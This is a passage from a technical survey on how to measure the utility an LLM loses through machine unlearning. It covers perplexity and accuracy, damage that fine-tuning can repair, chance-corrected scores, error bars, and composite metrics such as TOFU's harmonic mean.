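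Repetition is a likely cause, and another experiment in the same paper supports this. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced two of ELM's training targets with random ones, the model answered a virology question with a numbered list of the made-up word "crefactor". Its reverse perplexity was 9.5, better than the 11.0 of the complete method, which wrote sentences, so the test can give repetitive text a better score. The test does detect incoherent text. Removing only the part of ELM's training that keeps its text fluent raised reverse perplexity to 29.8, while MMLU stayed within a point.

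*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) measures repetition more directly, by the entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in a model's output. "The the the" contains only one distinct sequence of each length, so its entropy is zero. Models unlearned with GA also produced repetitive text in that paper. But words drawn at random from a dictionary would have high entropy, so entropy alone would miss this failure, which a high reverse perplexity can reveal.

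### Damage that fine-tuning repairs

Perplexity and accuracy can both make a temporary loss look permanent. After 100 GA requests at different learning rates had ruined two Yi-6B models, brief fine-tuning restored only one of them. Neither token accuracy nor the other tests had distinguished the two models beforehand.

| Yi-6B after 100 GA requests | Retain-set perplexity | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
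|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8 | 73.1 | 39.6 |
| Lower learning rate, unlearned | infinite | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 7.8 | 70.2 | 39.9 |
| Higher learning rate, unlearned | infinite | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 758,000 | 19.7 | 0.0 |

The fine-tuning text was the forget set of abstracts and code. It contained no commonsense questions or school maths and was far too small to teach a model arithmetic from scratch. The first model must therefore have kept these abilities even though it scored zero.

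Xu and colleagues explain this with an approximation. For a small change $\delta\theta$ in the weights,

$$\log p(y\mid x;\theta+\delta\theta) \approx \log p(y\mid x;\theta) + \nabla_\theta \log p(y\mid x;\theta)^{\top}\,\delta\theta$$

The second term can be large even if $\delta\theta$ is small, especially when the change is close to the output, where no later layers can reduce its effect. Suppose a model adds an adjustable constant to each token's logit, and unlearning raises the constant of one junk token by 30. If that token had a probability of $10^{-8}$ before, it now gets almost all of the probability in every context. Next-token accuracy drops to zero, and a perplexity of 7.8 becomes about 830,000. Every internal feature is intact, and correcting one number would restore the model. The score on a multiple-choice test that only compares the logits of the letters A to D would not change.

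Real unlearning changes many layers. Xu and colleagues offer the approximation as an argument and did not run an experiment that altered only the output layer. Their measurements of internal activations fit the approximation, because models whose activations had changed only slightly usually recovered.

They sort the outcomes by whether the retain set suffered too and whether fine-tuning restores performance on the forget set. Recoverable damage was common, with and without harm to the retain set, and permanent collapse was common under aggressive settings. Permanent loss confined to the forget set, which is the goal of unlearning, hardly ever occurred.

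The size of the internal change only roughly predicts whether damage is permanent. Xu and colleagues measured the average shift of each layer's activations along their two main directions. In Yi-6B, this shift distinguished recoverable from permanent damage before any fine-tuning. But the damage to Llama-3-8B-Instruct was permanent at a shift of 34, while Qwen3-14B recovered from a shift of 40, so a threshold for one model doesn't carry over to another.

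Perplexity can also make a repair look better than it is. After 100 NPO requests at the higher learning rate, fine-tuning lowered Yi-6B's retain-set perplexity from 598 to 42, but CommonsenseQA accuracy fell further, from 62.2% to 51.8%, and GSM8K accuracy stayed near zero. The fine-tuning text resembled the text used to measure perplexity, so training on it could lower perplexity without restoring other abilities.

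The amount of text needed to repair a model depends on where the text comes from. The next table gives token accuracy on the forget set after fine-tuning another Yi-6B model, for which GA had reduced this accuracy from 78.9% to zero. The first column gives the amount of fine-tuning text relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of text | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) | Unrelated text (%) |
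|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

The last column is the strongest evidence that the damage was superficial, because a model can't relearn the forgotten passages from unrelated text. But it doesn't prove that the model had retained them, because a model that had never seen these abstracts would also predict many of their tokens correctly, just from knowing English and how abstracts are usually written.

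Xu and colleagues found that nothing short of retraining raised accuracy above 0.03%. They tried rounding the weights to four bits, paraphrasing the prompts, adding a jailbreak prefix, and including five passages from the forget set as examples.

### Is recoverable damage a loss of utility?

One view is that a model has lost utility if it can't express what it knows, because people use the model as it comes. Someone who asks a maths question and gets "the the the" isn't helped by knowledge that is still somewhere in the weights. Most users can't fine-tune the model, and the failed attempts above suggest that they couldn't get the knowledge out with clever prompts either.

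The other view is that only knowledge that is gone should count as lost. Researchers already apply this standard to the forget set, where they don't accept that a model has forgotten something if a little fine-tuning brings it back. It would be inconsistent to call a hidden address "not erased" and hidden arithmetic "lost". The distinction also matters in practice, because a developer might be able to repair the first Yi-6B model with little effort but would have to replace the second with an earlier copy.

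Fine-tuning an unlearned model to repair it is useful only if it restores the model's abilities without the forgotten text, and so far it tends to restore both. The fine-tuning that returned GSM8K accuracy to 39.9% also raised token accuracy on the forget set to 80.0%, slightly above its level before unlearning. The method that came closest to targeted, lasting forgetting updates only the most influential weights. Even with that method, fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised retain accuracy by 2.4 points and forget accuracy by 9.1.

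The first view is therefore more convincing for judging a model that someone plans to deploy, and recoverable damage should count in full. But the second view is right that infinite perplexity and chance-level accuracy don't justify the word "destroyed", because Yi-6B had both and then recovered its maths ability.

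## How should the two measures be reported together?

The average accuracy of the 125M GPT-Neo model on nine tests fell from 43.4% to 39.9% during unlearning, a relative drop of about 8%. This figure understates the loss because random guessing would score about 30.9% on the same tests. The model's margin above chance fell from 12.5 points to 9.0, a drop of 28%.

### Accuracy above chance

The share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps is

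$$\frac{a_{\text{after}}-c}{a_{\text{before}}-c}$$

where $c$ is the chance level, here averaged over the nine tests.

Some benchmarks build the correction for guessing into their scores. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of audiovisual art, gives 1 point for a right answer and $-1/(K-1)$ for a wrong one, where $K$ is the number of options, which varies, so a guesser averages zero. The CORE benchmark, as *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) describes it, corrects each task for its random baseline and then averages. That gives a percentage point on COPA twice the weight of one on LAMBADA, because COPA has only 50 percentage points between guessing and a perfect score. The 2.7B GPT-Neo run that collapsed after 128 passages kept 18% of its above-chance accuracy by the formula above, and 22% if one rescales each test before averaging.

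The choice of floor matters more. About 70% of the above-chance points left in that run come from PubMedQA, where the model scored 57.9%. Giving the same answer to every question would probably score 57.6% there. With 57.6% as the floor for PubMedQA, the collapsed model keeps only 6%, and the 125M model's loss rises from 28% to 36%. The safer floor for each test is therefore the chance level or the best score from giving one answer throughout, whichever is higher.

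*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) adds a floor equal to the accuracy expected if the model gave each answer as often as it actually did, but independently of the question. For the ternary Qwen model that answered "A" to 98.6% of MMLU questions, this floor is about 23.0%, the same as its real score. Computing it requires the distribution of chosen answers before and after unlearning, which is worth reporting anyway.

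The share of above-chance accuracy kept is meaningless when the original model was already near chance. GPT-Neo 2.7B fell from 25.4% to 16.6% on ARC-Challenge. If chance is 25%, it lost 2,200% of its above-chance accuracy. Papers should report only the raw scores for such a test.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

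$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an accuracy score is 5 percentage points for a score of 50% on 100 COPA questions, and just under 0.4 points for a score of 25% on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score.

Chance correction magnifies this error. In one GPT-Neo run, COPA accuracy fell from 62% to 56%, so the model kept half of its above-chance accuracy. If the 56% score were one standard error higher or lower, that share would be 92% or 8%.

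Since both models answer the same questions, a paired comparison is usually more precise. If a share $l$ of the answers changes from right to wrong and a share $g$ from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{l+g-(l-g)^2}{n}}$$

If the 6-point drop on COPA came from six lost answers and no gains, the standard error is 2.4 points and the drop is probably real. If the model instead lost 20 answers and gained 14, the standard error is 5.8 points and the drop could easily be noise. The two averages are the same in both cases, so a paper should also report how many answers the model lost and gained.

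The formulas assume that questions are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated under that assumption. WikiText has the same problem because its test text comes from only 60 articles. An error bar for perplexity should therefore treat the article as the unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

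Tests that sample written answers have another source of noise, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. For a coding test with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a paired comparison, which falls to 1 to 2 points after averaging over repeated answers.

None of this accounts for the choice of forget set. The five 125M GPT-Neo runs differed only in the passages to be forgotten, yet their LAMBADA scores varied far more than sampling error could explain. With so few runs, it is best to list the results of each.

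### Perplexity as a change in loss

A rise in perplexity from 10 to 20 does the same damage per token as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000, because the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens halves in both cases. Reporting the change in average log-probability shows this directly, as a drop of 1 bit per token in each case.

One can also measure how much of its lead over a uniform guesser the model has kept. If $L$ is the average loss per token and $V$ the vocabulary size, this share is

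$$\frac{\ln V-L_{\text{after}}}{\ln V-L_{\text{before}}}$$

The next table applies both corrections to the GPT-Neo averages for 32 passages, assuming that the published perplexities are per token.

| Model | Above-chance accuracy kept | Rise in loss on *The Pile*, bits per token | Lead over a uniform guess kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 72% | 5.0 | 56% |
| 1.3B | 99% | 0.47 | 96% |
| 2.7B | 98% | 0.78 | 94% |

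A uniform guess is a very weak baseline, because a model that predicts from token frequencies alone would beat it. The share also has no lower limit, and for GPT-2 Large after gradient ascent (GA) it is roughly −600%. In such cases, it is clearer to report the bits per byte before and after unlearning, alongside the value for a uniform guess.

Percentage changes in perplexity are hard to compare between papers because the unit varies. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the evaluation harness reports bits per byte, perplexity per byte and perplexity per word. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) gives the conversion:

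$$\text{perplexity per word}=2^{\,(\text{bytes}/\text{words})\times\text{bits per byte}}$$

If a text averages 5.35 bytes per word and 3.4 bytes per token, and unlearning adds 0.1 bits per byte to the model's loss, perplexity rises by 7% when computed per byte, 27% per token and 45% per word. All three figures describe the same damage.

Averages over runs should also use the loss. The five 2.7B runs by Tang and colleagues had a mean perplexity of 4,926 on *The Pile*, but averaging their losses and converting back to perplexity gives about 276.

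The evaluation text must not come from the retain set or a very similar source. Measuring loss separately on several sources also shows which kinds of text are most affected. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a validation set of 18,523 documents that includes books, web pages, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia. For an unlearning experiment, one would remove whatever overlaps with the retain set and report the change in loss for each remaining source.

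### Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting

A method can preserve utility simply by forgetting less. If the 125M GPT-Neo runs had stopped about six updates earlier, GA would have appeared to damage utility much less.

Evaluations should record the forgetting score, accuracy and loss every few updates, and compare methods at the step where each reaches the same forgetting target. The natural target is the score of a model that never saw the forget set, or an estimate of that score from unseen text, as in the GPT-Neo experiments. Aiming for the lowest possible score would reward methods that go far below this target.

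Full curves are better than a single checkpoint because progress isn't always steady. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) plotted utility against forgetting after every pass. Gradient difference (GD) first lost a lot of utility while forgetting, then slowly regained utility while its forgetting score got worse. Ji and colleagues reported each method only at the pass with the best forgetting, which for a method like GD could be where utility was lowest.

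Sometimes a method jumps past the target between two checkpoints. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found a way to adjust the model afterwards. They mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The paper compared how much the methods forgot at similar levels of retention. For each method, it used the largest $\alpha$ that kept performance on other data close to the original model's. The score was extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete an answer from a short opening.

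On the 5% TOFU forgetting task with Llama-2-7B, GA brought extraction strength close to zero on both the forget and retain sets before mixing. After mixing, its forget score was 0.70, down from 0.77 before unlearning, so GA had removed almost nothing when damage to other data was kept tolerable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) reached a forget score of 0.11, with a slightly lower retention score (0.72 against 0.78). On the 1% task, however, GA had a better forget score than NPO (0.13 against 0.25).

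Extraction strength changed fairly smoothly with $\alpha$, so one could just as well raise $\alpha$ until forgetting reaches a target and then measure accuracy and perplexity. Those measurements describe a mixed model, so a paper should also report them for the model that training produced.

### A sample of the output

Every report should include some generated text, because a few sentences can answer questions that the two measures can't. Maini and colleagues print a Llama model's answer to a question about an invented author's plans. After two passes of KL-GA, the answer begins "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". The prompts should cover both the forgotten topic and unrelated ones, and they should be fixed in advance or drawn at random to keep researchers from picking whichever output suits their argument.

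### What do papers report now?

The survey by Qiu and colleagues lists 31 unlearning studies that used MMLU and 25 that used ARC, but only 8 that used MT-Bench and 6 that used GSM8K. Most of the evidence on utility therefore comes from multiple-choice tests. The survey also describes low perplexity as a sign of both a confident model and fluent output, so a paper reporting perplexity needs to state where the text came from and which model scored it.

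MMLU's average can hide uneven results across subjects. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a score called Harmony, which measures how evenly a model's performance is spread across a benchmark's subdomains, and recommends reporting it alongside accuracy. For unlearning, scores on the subjects closest to the forget set would be even more useful.

TOFU combines accuracy-like and perplexity-like measures in one utility score. It tests the model on questions about the invented authors it was not meant to forget, real authors, and world facts. For each set, it measures the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and how probable a correct answer is relative to false ones. For the invented authors, it averages the probability per token, which gives the inverse of perplexity, so a perplexity of 100 on the answers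 becomes a probability score of 0.01.

The utility score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that one very low number would noticeably lower the score. If eight of the numbers are 0.6 and the ninth falls to 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.53 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) extend this score with a classifier that detects gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors. They divide both parts by the original model's values and take the harmonic mean again.

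They also tested the metrics, using 30 models trained with the target knowledge and 30 trained without it. Extraction strength separated the two groups with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, and the plain probability of the answer scored 0.82. Extraction strength also changed less when the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. But all twelve metrics measured forgetting or privacy. The researchers used utility only to exclude models that had lost more than 20% of it, and *Open-MMUnlearning* repeats that design for models that process images, so neither paper tested whether a utility score detects damage.

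*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) reports a summary score equal to forgetting minus damage to the retain set, both measured relative to the original model. Next to it, the paper reports MMLU accuracy, a repetition score (lower means more repetitive) and the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the unlearned model's answer to the original's. It marks any value that falls past a stated limit, such as a drop of more than 2 points on MMLU.

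The panel was useful for evaluating JensUn, a method whose losses are based on a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions. On TOFU, JensUn had the second-best summary score of nine methods, 88.3, and MMLU fell only from 66.6% to 65.3%. But its repetition score fell from 546 to 236, and the judge preferred its answers in 11% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. However, the panel doesn't include perplexity on a fixed text, and each final result comes from a single run.

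### Is a single score useful?

Researchers sometimes need a single number to choose the best settings for a method, as when Dorna and colleagues tried 27 for each one. Fixing the rule for calculating that number in advance also prevents authors from emphasising whichever measure favours their method. The harmonic mean is a sensible choice because a good multiple-choice score can't make up for gibberish from a collapsed model.

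Very different models can get the same summary score. A harmonic mean of 0.08 may come from one near-zero score among nine or from nine scores of 0.08. The summary score of Yüce and colleagues can't fall below zero, so on another benchmark DPO scored 0.0, the same as the untouched model, even though DPO caused more damage than forgetting.

The ranking also depends on what goes into the score. When Dorna and colleagues combined forgetting, privacy and utility, GD came last of eight methods with a score of 0.009. When they left privacy out, it came first with 0.87. A model that had never seen the forget set would score only about 0.47 on the second formula, so GD got its high score by forgetting too much. A single score is therefore fine for choosing settings, but the published comparison should show the separate measures.

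### Reading the two measures together

Researchers should set the limits for "mostly kept" and "much higher" before the experiment and make them wider than the sampling error. The examples come from experiments described earlier, and perplexity is measured on WikiText.

| Accuracy above chance | Perplexity on fixed text | Likely meaning | Example | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly kept | Little changed | No broad damage to what the tests cover | Llama-2-7B after NPO: accuracy 56.2% → 56.1%, perplexity 9.0 → 9.0 | Written answers; subjects close to the forget set |
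| Mostly kept | Much higher | Some correct tokens have become extremely unlikely, but the listed options keep roughly their order | GPT-2 Large after forgetting three characters with KL-GA: ARC-Easy 44.6%, perplexity 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | Loss on individual tokens; total probability of the answer letters; generated text |
| Much lower | Little changed | The model still predicts running text but has lost knowledge or the ability to answer in the test's format; the text may also resemble the retain set | Llama-2-7B after GD, a partial case: accuracy 56.2% → 49.0%, perplexity 9.0 → 9.2 | Distribution of chosen answers; another answer-selection rule; other text |
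| Much lower | Much higher | Collapse: the model is unusable as it stands, though its abilities may be recoverable | OPT-2.7B after GA: accuracy 47.6% → 36.7%, perplexity 15.6 → 1.1 × 10⁷¹ | Generated text; brief fine-tuning; an earlier checkpoint |
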